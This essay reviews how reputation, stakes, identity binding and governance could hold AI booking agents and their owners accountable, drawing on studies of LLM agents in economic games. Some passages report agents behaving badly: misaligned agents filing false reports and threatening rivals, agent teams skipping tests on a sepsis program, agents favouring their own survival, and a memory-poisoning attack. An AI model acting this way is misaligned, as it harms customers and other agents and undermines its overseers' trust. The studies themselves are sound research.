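If rebuilding costs four months' income, the agency loses £10,000 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³), or about £37,000, so selling the details pays. If rebuilding costs ten months' income, the loss is about £80,000 and selling does not pay. If the agency would also forfeit a £25,000 stake, the loss in the first case rises to about £62,000 and selling no longer pays.

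That stake soon becomes too small if B grows. Suppose B's income and the value of the medical details both double. Four months' income would then be worth about £74,000, and the agency would lose £99,000, including the stake, but gain £120,000. Gatta and colleagues avoid this problem by making the stake in their model proportional to the agent's business.

So far, the agency has been certain to be caught. If only one such harm in five reaches the record, its expected loss in the ten-month case falls from £80,000 to £16,000, and selling the details pays again. The earlier condition for deterrence now includes a stake, so cheating pays when

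*g* > *p* × (*R* + *S*),

where *R* is the value of the lost income, *S* is the stake, and *g* and *p* are again the gain and the chance that the harm reaches the record. Even a permanent ban would not be enough here. All of B's future income is worth £200,000, and a fifth of that is £40,000.

The punishment also depends on how much of its old record the agent keeps. Gatta and colleagues compare a cheat that must start again under a new name with one that keeps its old name and gets a lower score. Cheating is generally more attractive when the cheat keeps its name, because a long record continues to bring in business. With thousands of good bookings, B would lose much less from a bad rating than from a closed account.

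### A registry full of empty names

ERC-8004, the set of public registries on blockchains, is a real market in which names cost very little. Xiong and colleagues collected all its registrations and ratings on three blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026, along with the fees, the related payments and the files describing the agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
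| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents had little more than a name. On Ethereum, 53% had no descriptive file, and 1% of the owners held more than half of the agents. Some of this concentration is innocent. One platform on Base registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts. The system has continued to grow, and an updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026.

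The roughly 155,000 reviews were no better. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% had neither proof of payment nor a link to a particular job. Reviewers might have bought something without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues also checked payment histories on Base. About 94% of the reviewers there had made no payments of the type the study looked for.

The scores are also hard to interpret, because a reviewer can enter almost any number. Some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, and 730 entries on Base record an agent's revenue. One extreme entry can therefore distort a simple average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

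Capping scores at 100 would not help much, because most agents have few ratings. An agent with five ratings that average 88 needs only one rating of 100 to raise its average to 90. The median agent on each blockchain could reach 90 with a single top rating, for the price in the table. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, but even that is 259 times what the rating cost.

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to whoever first funded it and flagged accounts that shared a funder. A shared funder does not prove collusion, since a company might pay the set-up costs of unrelated customers. But the largest groups also reviewed long lists of agents using the same scores and tags, which suggests automation. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged reviews raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered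 it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of accounts with the same funder. These changes would make fake reviews more expensive, but the first two could also prevent the elderly woman's complaint from having any effect. A few one-star ratings among thousands of good ones would barely change a median. If the registry accepted only blockchain payments as evidence, it would reject her complaint because she had paid by card.

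### Does an agent have a self to lose?

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation requires a persistent self, which agents built on language models lack even when they keep the same name. On this view, making new names expensive would not be enough. The paper compares rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, in which distinct personalities share one body. Courts have never settled how to hold such a person responsible, and an agent lacks even a single body.

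Part of the argument is that an agent is made of replaceable parts. The ticket agency can change B's language model, instructions, tools or memory while B keeps its name and ratings. The agency could build B's record with a careful model and then switch to a cheap one.

B's personality is also easy to change. In one study that Hu and colleagues cite, giving a model a different character to play made its output up to six times as toxic. In another, models drifted away from their trained character much faster in conversations that resembled therapy. An anxious customer waiting for an operation might have such a conversation with B without anyone intending it.

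People usually remember being punished, but a model's weights do not change when a customer complains. An agent may keep notes between conversations, but its owner can delete them and outsiders may be able to corrupt them. One attack planted false memories in agents with 98.2% success, using only ordinary queries. An agent whose notes recorded a punishment might express remorse, but only until the notes were removed.

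Finally, copying makes agents disposable. If B gets a bad reputation, the agency can replace it with an identical agent. A competitor may also be able to imitate a trusted agent by studying its answers. Hu and colleagues conclude that ratings would be harmful, because people give more important jobs to agents with high scores. An agent could complete thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours and then use its score to commit one large fraud.

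These are serious objections to using a record for prediction, since A can learn little from B's past bookings if the agency replaced B's model last night. But copying can also make prediction easier. As long as the agency doesn't change B, every copy has the same model and instructions, so complaints from a few hundred customers are evidence about how B will treat the next one. One human clerk's conduct is much weaker evidence about how another clerk will behave.

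The objections are weaker when a record is used for deterrence, because B does not have to remember or fear anything. The record can deter the ticket agency, which chooses B's model, writes its instructions and would remember losing £80,000.

### Punishing the owner

Customers can still rely on a restaurant's name after it changes its cook and its whole menu, because the owner loses money if the food gets worse. Hu and colleagues accept that company reputations work this way, since shareholders, managers and employees bear the consequences. They also accept that today's agent services have identifiable operators who can be held responsible, but they expect this to become less common as chains of delegation get longer and some agents end up with no owner.

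Suppose the ticket agency rents B from a developer who built it on an AI company's model. The AI company then updates the model, and B starts frightening customers. The agency would take the blame for something it neither chose nor understood. Hu and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

But the agency chose the developer and could have tested the update. It can also demand compensation or switch to another supplier. If enough agencies did so, the developer would lose money and have a reason to complain to the AI company. Punishing the agency can therefore influence people further up the supply chain, though a small agency has little power over a large AI company.

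Agents without owners are harder to deal with. Hu and colleagues point to programs on blockchains that already control their own wallets and produce new versions of themselves. Such a program has no owner to fine, but A can refuse to do business with it. Regulated finance already works roughly this way. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that before a software agent can become a counterparty there, it must go through identity checks and someone must settle who is liable for it. On open blockchains it can trade without either step. Ownerless agents are therefore mainly a danger in markets that choose to admit them.

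A more ordinary way to escape a bad record is through a company that exists only on paper. Ian Carroll's "Stripe, Inc" showed that registering one is easy. The ticket agency's director could close the agency and open another the next day. To prevent this, the record would have to follow the people who control the company, which would reduce their privacy.

If an agent has a lasting owner, punishment can still deter misconduct that the owner would otherwise choose or tolerate. But it does not make B predictable, because an honest owner might install an update without noticing that it had made B worse, and customers would suffer until someone complained.

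### Raising the cost of a fresh start

Identity binding makes whitewashing harder, because a new agent would still lead back to the same owner. In the example of the medical details, the agency might lose all £200,000 of B's future income, instead of the £37,000 or £80,000 it costs to rebuild a name. If one harm in five reached the record, the expected loss would be £40,000, which is still too little to deter the agency. The agency would also need a stake of more than £100,000, or investigators would have to find more of the harms. If they found one in three, the expected loss from a permanent ban would be about £67,000, more than the agency would gain.

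A stake can work even when nobody knows who the owner is, because someone else already holds the money. Losing a stake is therefore one of the few penalties available against an agent without an owner. Someone still has to decide when the agent forfeits the stake, and honest agents lose whatever they could have earned with the money while it is held.

Gatta and colleagues find that if locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can make cheating relatively more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. In the version of the model they solved exactly, though, this effect was never strong enough to make an agent switch from honesty to cheating. Larger stakes can also lead honest agents to put less effort into quality, because extra business earns them less.

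Many small agencies could not afford a stake of £100,000, which is ten months of B's income. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) describes the same dilemma in networks that require people to invest money in their connections. A price high enough to deter even casual attackers excludes people who can't pay it, but a rich attacker can treat any price that most people can afford as a minor business expense.

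Hu and colleagues prefer to tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its model, instructions, tools and memory. Changing any of these would trigger new tests and reset the agent's reputation. This addresses the problem of prediction, since B could no longer use a careful model's record to sell a cheap one. They would also monitor agents continuously, and the system would restrict or shut down any agent that departed from its declared behaviour.

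They acknowledge that nobody has settled how much detail the link should cover. If every change counted, B would need new tests after each conversation, because its memory changes each time. If only the model counted, the agency could rewrite the sales script without new tests.

Resetting the whole record would also erase complaints, so the agency could get rid of the elderly woman's complaint by changing a comma in B's instructions. It would be better to attach successful bookings to the version of B that made them, and complaints to the agency. A new version would then have to earn trust again, but earlier complaints would stay on the agency's record.

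### Limiting what a cheat can take

Another approach accepts that some fake agents will get in and limits how much they can steal. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) presents a payment system in which each agent trusts specific others up to a fixed amount of money. One agent can pay another only through a chain of these trust links with enough unused trust to cover the payment.

Suppose A trusts a hotel agent with up to £500, and the hotel agent trusts B with up to £200. When A pays B £188 for a ticket, the system reserves £188 on both links. If A reports that all went well, the system frees the £188 and gives A a direct link to B worth the same amount. If A reports fraud, the system permanently cuts both links by £188, and B can then receive at most £12 through that chain.

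This is the kind of asymmetric system that can resist fakes. Money from an honest agent can reach a dishonest one only through a link that some honest agent has granted. If those links add up to £200, B and 10,000 fake sellers together can never put more than £200 at risk at one time, even if they all praise each other. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk stayed constant under AgentValve, but it grew in proportion to the number of fakes when they instead set spending limits by the total number of good reviews or the total value of reported sales. Approving a payment over a single direct link cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

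C might try to damage the market by buying from other sellers and falsely reporting fraud, since every report destroys some trust. AgentValve limits this by requiring a buyer to build trust through real payments first. If chains can have at most six links, C can destroy at most £5 of trust between honest agents for each pound it has paid to honest sellers.

The system can also block honest trade. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum payments and tried to send sample payments across it. Only 13% to 50% of the payments got through, depending on how many chains they allowed and how long the chains could be. No setting would have helped 44% of the sample payments, because the network had too little trust between the two sides. On a much denser artificial network, the most generous settings let every payment through.

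A new seller can get its first link by paying the system a non-refundable fee in return for an equal amount of trust from one of the founding agents. This fee is another form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described. The system also depends on the founding agents being honest.

The limit applies only to the money at risk at any one time, so losses can still add up. If a buyer doesn't report fraud before the deadline, the system frees the reserved trust and the seller can cheat again. The elderly woman didn't discover her loss until weeks after the sale, when the deadline might already have passed. A limit on payments also doesn't reduce the £60,000 that the agency could make from medical details.

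A would have received its ticket and reported that all went well, so every booking would increase the amount that A trusted B with. To protect people like the elderly woman, the system would need another rule that cut B's links whenever an ombudsman upheld a customer's complaint. The ticket agency could return under a new name, but it would have to pay the entry fee again and start with only as much trust as it had paid for.

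## Do language-model agents act on reputation and punish harm to humans?

Unless a marketplace or an overseer punishes B directly, the elderly woman's complaint matters only if agents like A read it and act on it. Most current agents run on language models, and researchers have tested these models in many of the games that economists and biologists use to study people. With records, the models can keep cooperation going among strangers, and some will accept a loss to punish unfairness towards a third party. But they often ignore a record unless someone tells them how to use it. No published experiment seems to have tested whether they would turn down a good deal because the other side had harmed a human.

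### Donation games and gossip

In December 2024, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* reported a donation game among copies of a single model. Each of 12 agents started with 10 units and could give any share of them to a partner, who received twice the amount given. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see what the recipient had last given to someone else. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

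Agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, while those on OpenAI's GPT-4o became less generous and those on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. The Claude agents still failed to build cooperation in two of their five runs. The first generation in those two runs gave away 44% and 47% of its resources on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome.

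Those models are now long out of date. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested eight others, most of them from 2025, and told each agent to maximise its own long-term gain. When only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did, the four models that the study classes as reasoning models never helped anyone. The researchers then let each recipient broadcast a comment about the donor to the whole group. Cooperation rose to between 69% and 100% among the four reasoning models, and was between 60% and 99% among the four chat models.

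The reasoning models followed their incentives closely. When the game had a known end, after which a bad reputation would no longer hurt them, they mostly refused to help, even when gossip was possible. They also tended to help less when future payoffs counted for less. This behavior roughly matches what the theory of indirect reciprocity predicts for selfish players. Under the same theory, A has no selfish reason to avoid a seller that serves travel agents well, so a model with instructions like these would probably book with B.

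Gossip worked fairly well even when some agents lied. In one test, two agents never helped anyone, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the other agents still earned more than the two liars, partly because they compared the gossip with their own experience. But this habit would work against the elderly woman, because A has seen B deliver thousands of tickets on time and might dismiss her complaint as slander. A would sometimes be right to be suspicious. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email and chat accounts for two weeks and saw them pass libellous claims to one another.

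Zhu and colleagues also replaced the comments with a bare 1 or 0. Cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed on what the digits meant, and several models did worse even with that agreement. A written record such as "told a customer that one seat remained when there were forty" may therefore influence other agents more than a low score.

### How models judge those who deal with cheats

A might also avoid B to protect its own reputation, if other agents would think less of it for doing business with a cheat. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, examined how 21 models make such judgments. They wrote 43,200 short examples in which one person helps or refuses to help another with something like money or food. Each example stated whether the model already considered the second person good or bad, and the model had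 to rate the first person.

When the second person was good, all the models except the small and old Llama 2 7B rated helping as good and refusing as bad, as expected. When the second person was bad, most models still rated helping as good. Only one, Llama 3.3 70B, came close to stern judging, the norm under which A would lose standing by booking with B. In most model families, newer and larger versions were more willing to excuse someone for refusing to help a bad person. Observers like these would not think less of A for either avoiding B or booking with it.

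Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of people who judged each other by these norms. Cooperation reached about 96% under stern judging, 75% under the lenient norm that most model families are approaching, and 51% under image scoring, which ignores whom a person helps or refuses. But stern judging worked only when everyone had the same opinion of each person. When each observer formed a private opinion, cooperation under Llama 3.3's norm fell almost to zero. Someone who refuses to help a cheat looks like a cheat to an observer who hasn't heard about the first offence. A market would therefore need a public list of upheld complaints if its agents were to shun B's trading partners.

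A well-meant instruction can shift these judgments the wrong way. When the researchers told several models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. An observer with that instruction would mark A down for turning B away. Nearly all the models also judged people differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, and the topic of the example affected their judgments even more. The examples were about people helping people, so nobody knows how well the results carry over to agents choosing suppliers. Still, they suggest that a market should write its rule down instead of relying on each model's judgment of what is bad.

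### Records that agents don't use

An agent may correctly identify a bad partner and still not act on that knowledge. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of projects, each with five issues to settle. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had a secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each project, the agents updated their private trust scores for one another and carried only those scores into the next project. The models included GPT-5.4-Mini, Grok-4.1-Fast and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

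The scores identified the saboteur within a few projects. But agents with the scores reached significantly more deals than agents without them only when the researchers also explained how to use the scores. With that guidance, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents trusted all partners equally until the prompt told them to consider past behaviour. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated a market in which customers cannot tell how much treatment they need and depend on the expert who sells it, as drivers depend on mechanics. Dealing repeatedly with the same customers did little to keep the experts honest, because the customers did not punish dishonesty. Adding reputations had mixed effects. Experts told to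 care about overall efficiency overcharged less but sold more unnecessary treatment.

A's owner could probably fix this weakness easily by telling A to look up each seller's upheld complaints and reject any seller that had misled a customer in the past year. Merely giving A access to the list of complaints, or a trust score for B, might not help.

### Paying to punish

The closest evidence on whether A would spend £12 to avoid B comes from a game in which an onlooker can punish unfairness. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which one player divides 30 points between itself and another. The onlooker has 10 points and can spend up to 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings, but gains no points by doing so. The researchers compared 4,068 simulated participants, running on four models, with more than 1,000 people.

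All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became less fair and less as the price of punishing rose. The models already punished heavily at a split of 16 to 14, and punished about as much at 20 to 10. They also gave less weight to the price, although the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people on this. If A behaved like this, it would pay £12 to avoid B, but it might also pay the same to avoid a seller that had once been slightly unfair.

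A may well behave differently. The onlooker in the game spends its own points, whereas A would be spending the traveller's money. Each simulated participant also played a human persona and had little to consider besides the unfair split. A would be booking a flight and might treat the complaint as one detail among many.

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, agents were also more likely to punish a selfish player when others could see them do it (64.8% did, compared with 48.9% when nobody could see). Publishing which sellers A books with might therefore make A stricter, though it would also reveal where its customers travel.

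Willingness to punish does not always improve outcomes. When the 2024 donation game let donors spend their own resources to destroy a partner's, Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents did so in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than without the option.

Punishing an agent may also fail to change its behaviour. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used model agents to repeat a study in which players pay into a common pot and can then fine one another. In the original study, the option to fine raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens. Among model agents, final contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. B might likewise behave no differently after losing A's business, but the ticket agency would notice the lost income and could rewrite B's instructions.

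### Agents that report their rivals

Another agent gives up less by reporting B than by boycotting it. Some rules in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations protected people. They barred marketing agents from making deceptive claims to the simulated customers, and chatbots from giving harmful answers or violating users' privacy. Rule-abiding agents reported rivals that broke these rules. However, the reporter gave up nothing and could remove a competitor, so this does not show that an agent would make a sacrifice to protect a human.

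The same incentive explains why misaligned agents filed false reports in two of the three settings. Models trained on more bad advice and insecure code filed more false reports. A few of these agents also threatened competitors or tried to recruit others to report them. When Ye and Steinhardt instead told ordinary models to win at all costs, false reports removed most agents from the fishery within three rounds.

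The simplest improvement was to have a small language model compare each report with what the accused agent had recently done. This helped in almost every combination of setting and type of bad agent, but a liar whose report failed the check could file another. Ye and Steinhardt next tried removing any agent whose report failed. That worked very well against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, but it also removed honest agents that had made one mistake, and in one case it did worse than removing agents at random.

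Giving each reporter a reliability score was less drastic. If *v* of an agent's reports have passed the check and *f* have failed, its score is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new reporter starts with a score of two thirds. Each report adds the reporter's score to the accused agent's running total, and the system checks the accused only when that total reaches two thirds. A liar can keep its score from falling far by mixing true reports with false ones. After ten of each, its score is still 12/23, or about 0.52.

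The best design makes each false report count for more than the last. The first counts *k* times, the second 2*k* times, and so on, so the score becomes

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

If *k* is 3, the agent with ten true and ten false reports now has a score of 12/178, or about 0.07. It would take about ten such liars to trigger a single check. This design came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

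The elderly woman would do fairly well under these rules, because one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. But C could use a new name for each false report and start at two thirds every time, so reporters, like sellers, would need identities that are hard to replace. The checker would also need access to B's conversation with the woman, whereas in the simulations it could always see what the accused had done.

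### When nobody in particular is responsible

A company might split the traveller's booking among several agents, with one searching for flights, another comparing prices and a third paying. Any of them could look up B's record, but each might leave it to the others.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that this happens in software work. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost. The researchers repeated each set-up about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

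Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, produced programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but no more than about 5 for the two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A model's good conduct when working alone is therefore weak evidence of how a team of its copies will behave.

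Transcripts of the sepsis task suggest why. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. Teams that did discover this were also less likely to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but for much less of the gap on the news task.

The most reliable way to close the gap was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to fix anything that broke them. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably work, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. The company booking the traveller's flight could similarly appoint one agent to check sellers, with the power to veto a purchase. In a market of agents from many companies, it is less clear who could appoint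 such an agent, and asking every agent to look out for mistreated customers might achieve little.

### A taste for AI prose

Even an agent that checks complaints might give too little weight to one written by a person. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models to choose between two products, scientific papers or films. Both options were actually the same item, described once by a person and once by a model. When GPT-4 wrote the model's description of a product, the five models chose that option 89% of the time on average, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%).

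The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, who could also state no preference, and the models are now old. Still, the difference for products is large. The owner of a small guesthouse who writes her own listing could lose bookings to a competitor with the same rooms and an AI-written listing.

The models were not told who had written each text, so the result does not show that they side with other AIs. They may just like a certain style. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to see whether each model favoured its own writing over that of other models. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. All five models seem to share a taste for AI prose, with no detectable preference for their own.

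The experiment also did not involve complaints. But the ticket agency would probably have an AI write its reply to the elderly woman, and if the same preference applied, A would find the reply more convincing than it should. An ombudsman's verdict in a standard form would avoid the problem, because A would not have to compare the two sides' prose. The woman could also have an AI write her complaint.

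### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether an agent would avoid a useful partner that had harmed a human. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested whether agents would harm humans themselves, by having 11 models choose between their own survival and leaving alone a forbidden resource that humans needed. The models' behavior varied widely, and many behaved worse when resources were scarce. But an agent that would never harm a human itself might still do business with one that had.

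The missing experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could give A a series of bookings, each with a choice between B and C, and change one thing at a time in B's record:

| Complaint on B's record | What A's choices would show |
|---|---|
| None | How often A picks the dearer seller anyway |
| B lost a buyer's booking | How much A pays to protect its own principal |
| B misled another company's agent, and the company lost £310 | How much A pays over harm to a business |
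| B misled a human customer, who lost £310 | How much A pays over harm to a person |

The marketplace in the experiment should guarantee a full refund and a replacement seat if B fails to deliver. Otherwise A might avoid B only because it took the woman's complaint as a warning about its own ticket. Researchers would then raise C's price until A chose C only half the time. Suppose this happened when C charged £2 more than B if B had a clean record, and £14 more if B had misled a person. A would then be putting a price of £12 on the harm.

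They would also need to vary A's instructions. They might ask A only for a cheap and reliable flight in one version, mention that the traveller cares how sellers treat people in another, and forbid buying from sellers that mislead customers in a third. A should be free to ask the traveller what to do, because an agent that secretly spends its principal's money on punishing strangers isn't trustworthy either.

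Some precautions follow from the studies of AI prose. B and C should swap places in half the bookings, because in one set of Żatuchin's comparisons, one model chose the first item 92% of the time. The complaints should come in both human and AI prose. About 400 bookings per condition would usually be enough to tell a 50% refusal rate from a 40% one, but Żatuchin's calculations suggest that adding more models is better than testing a few of them thousands of times.

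A second stage could show A's choices to other agents and measure whether they became less willing to deal with A after it booked with B. If they didn't, A's only reasons to pay the extra £12 would be its training and instructions, and the companies that provide those would decide how much weight A gives to the elderly woman's £310.

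## Who would set and enforce the rules, and could agents avoid them?

A developer could tell every copy of A to avoid sellers that have misled a customer. Someone would have to decide what counts as misleading, which complaints to uphold and when A may buy from B again. On the web, browser makers gained similar power because people reach websites through their software. Agents connect in many different ways, so it is less obvious who could become their root of trust, the party whose approval all other credentials ultimately depend on.

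### Who could cut B off?

| Candidate | What it can take from B | What it gains or loses by acting | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The language model B runs on | Loses B's fees, probably to a competitor | Investors, customers, regulators |
| Cloud company | B's servers | Loses B's fees, probably to a competitor | Investors, customers, regulators |
| Payment company | The ability to take cards | Loses a fee on each sale; avoids disputes and bad publicity | Investors, banks, regulators |
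| Domain registrar | B's domain and agent registration | Loses a small yearly fee | Investors, the bodies that run the domain system |
| Industry consortium | Its certificate | Gains credibility; may annoy members | Its member companies |
| Government | The right to trade | Gains public trust; may lose tax if the agency moves abroad | Courts and, in a democracy, voters |
| Open registry | Usually nothing | Little either way | Whoever can change its code |

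A model developer can often monitor how customers use its models, so it might notice B's sales tactics before anyone complained. But B could switch to a competitor's model, or to one that anybody can download. Developers also face accusations themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has said that it supports open standards that don't leave control with a few gatekeepers. It has a commercial interest in such standards, because a competitor that controlled the standard could shut out agents built on Anthropic's models.

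Payment companies have already forced a business to protect people who were not party to the payments. In December 2020, after a newspaper column described videos of rape and child abuse on Pornhub, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments there. Within days the site removed every video from unverified users, which was most of its content. But card companies earn a fee on each sale, which gives them a reason to keep processing payments, and newspapers would probably not report a case involving an elderly woman's £310. Card companies can also use this power against people whom no court has found guilty. They stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks in 2010, and Iceland's Supreme Court did not order Visa's local partner to resume until 2013.

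Domain companies have the most influence over the Agent Name Service (ANS). Rudra (2026) reports in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* that three of the five members of the ANS's first steering committee work for GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and every agent in the system needs one. Cloudflare and DigiCert, which sell related services, are also among the eleven organisations involved. After an election due within a year, no company may hold half or more of the seats.

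ANS does not judge conduct, but two of its backers, GoDaddy and Cloudflare, have done so elsewhere. In August 2017 GoDaddy dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer, which had mocked a woman killed at a protest in Charlottesville, and Cloudflare dropped it days later. Cloudflare's chief executive told staff that he had done it because he woke up in a bad mood, and that nobody should have that power. The site returned at other addresses.

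Anyone may run a rival ANS registry, so B could keep operating after losing one registration. However, under the draft by Courtney and colleagues, agents' software would download a list of all "compliant" registries, and whoever decides which registries comply could become a gatekeeper. A separate project, the Agent Community, wants to run web addresses ending in .agent and is designing safety standards that agents would have to meet to keep their names. Those standards could include a rule against deceiving customers, though B could avoid it by choosing an address with a different ending.

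Industry consortia represent more companies, but mostly from the same industry. The Agent2Agent project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* gives all eight seats on the committee that runs the A2A protocol to companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM. No consumer group holds any of the 13 seats on this committee and the ANS committee combined. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), another consortium, had 305 member organisations in October, including a bank and a charity.

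Governments are also interested in agent identity, though not always to protect individuals. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system that covers AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). He was talking about which agents may use government systems and data. Singapore's framework of January 2026 is broader and calls for every agent to have a verifiable identity and a record of who authorised its actions, according to *Trust Without Trusting* (2026). *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a registry with the state, or an authority it appoints, as the root of trust. Blycha and colleagues want an independent legal registry that ties each agent to a responsible person or company.

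Open registries such as ERC-8004 are at the other extreme. Nobody can expel B, so A would have to decide whose reviews to believe.

One organisation can make rulings and another can enforce them. In the *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), a central root stops serving any infrastructure operator that a separate governance process has made inactive, even if the operator still holds an old credential. For booking agents, a public ombudsman, which has no customers to lose, could rule on the woman's complaint, and a payment company could then act on the ruling within hours.

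### Whose norms?

Even honest authorities will disagree about what protects people. Suppose B charges a customer from a poor district £150 for the seat to Lisbon and a banker £230. One authority might ban this, because the same software could charge the elderly woman more when her messages sound desperate. Another might allow it as long as B discloses it, because a single price of £188 would stop the poorer customer from travelling. European Union law is closer to the second view, since sellers may use software to personalise prices but must tell consumers when they do. Lawmakers in several American states have proposed bans.

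A narrow set of common minimum rules would leave this question out. It could require agents to disclose that they are AIs, honour refunds, stop when an authorised person tells them to, and make no false claims about facts such as seat numbers. These rules have wide support and breaches leave evidence, so authorities in different countries could recognise each other's findings. But sellers might assume that meeting the minimum is all they ought to do.

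If certifiers competed, a traveller who objected to personalised prices could tell A to insist on a stricter certificate. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) discusses a version of this in which governments license private auditors and insurers to compete in certifying agents. But B would look for the most lenient certifier, as bond issuers may do with credit ratings. An honest seller might also need several certificates to satisfy different buyers.

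The two can work together. If every certifier had to enforce the minimum, B could not escape the rule against lying by choosing a lenient certifier, and travellers could still ask for more than the minimum. The dispute over prices would then affect only the optional certificates. A body would still have to license the certifiers and check their work, and it would be the root of trust.

### Small sellers

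Suppose a certificate requires a £2,000 audit and a seller earns £8 a booking. B takes 100 bookings a day, so it earns the price of the audit in two and a half days. A new seller with five bookings a day needs 50 days. If buyers demanded eight different certificates, each with its own £2,000 audit, the new seller would need more than a year.

Charging each seller in proportion to its sales would remove most of this disadvantage. Tomašev and colleagues also want disclosure rules to depend on a company's size. A very small seller could start with only the automatic checks and a low sales limit, though its first customers would have less protection.

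### Cartels and competition law

The largest sellers might write a safety standard that they can easily meet and newcomers can't. Something like this may have happened with gas burners in the United States. The American Gas Association, whose members included utilities and burner manufacturers, twice declined to approve a burner made by Radiant, and utilities then refused to supply gas for it. Radiant claimed that its competitors had influenced the tests, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that this, if true, would violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law.

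Companies can rig even a vote open to many members. In 1980 steel companies recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which would have competed with steel ones. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A limit on the seats any one company may hold, like the one in the ANS charter, would not prevent several companies from doing this together.

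A boycott can also be illegal even if its target has done something wrong. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dressmakers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. It said the boycott would have been illegal even if the copying was also illegal. Travel agents who agreed among themselves to shun B could therefore be breaking the law, even though B had deceived the elderly woman.

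Competition law leaves room for joint standards. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal, unless the group had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. A trust scheme strong enough to deter B might well have that kind of power or control. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are fairly favourable to standards on matters such as human rights and working conditions. They call for, among other things, an open process, voluntary membership, and freedom for members to set stricter rules.

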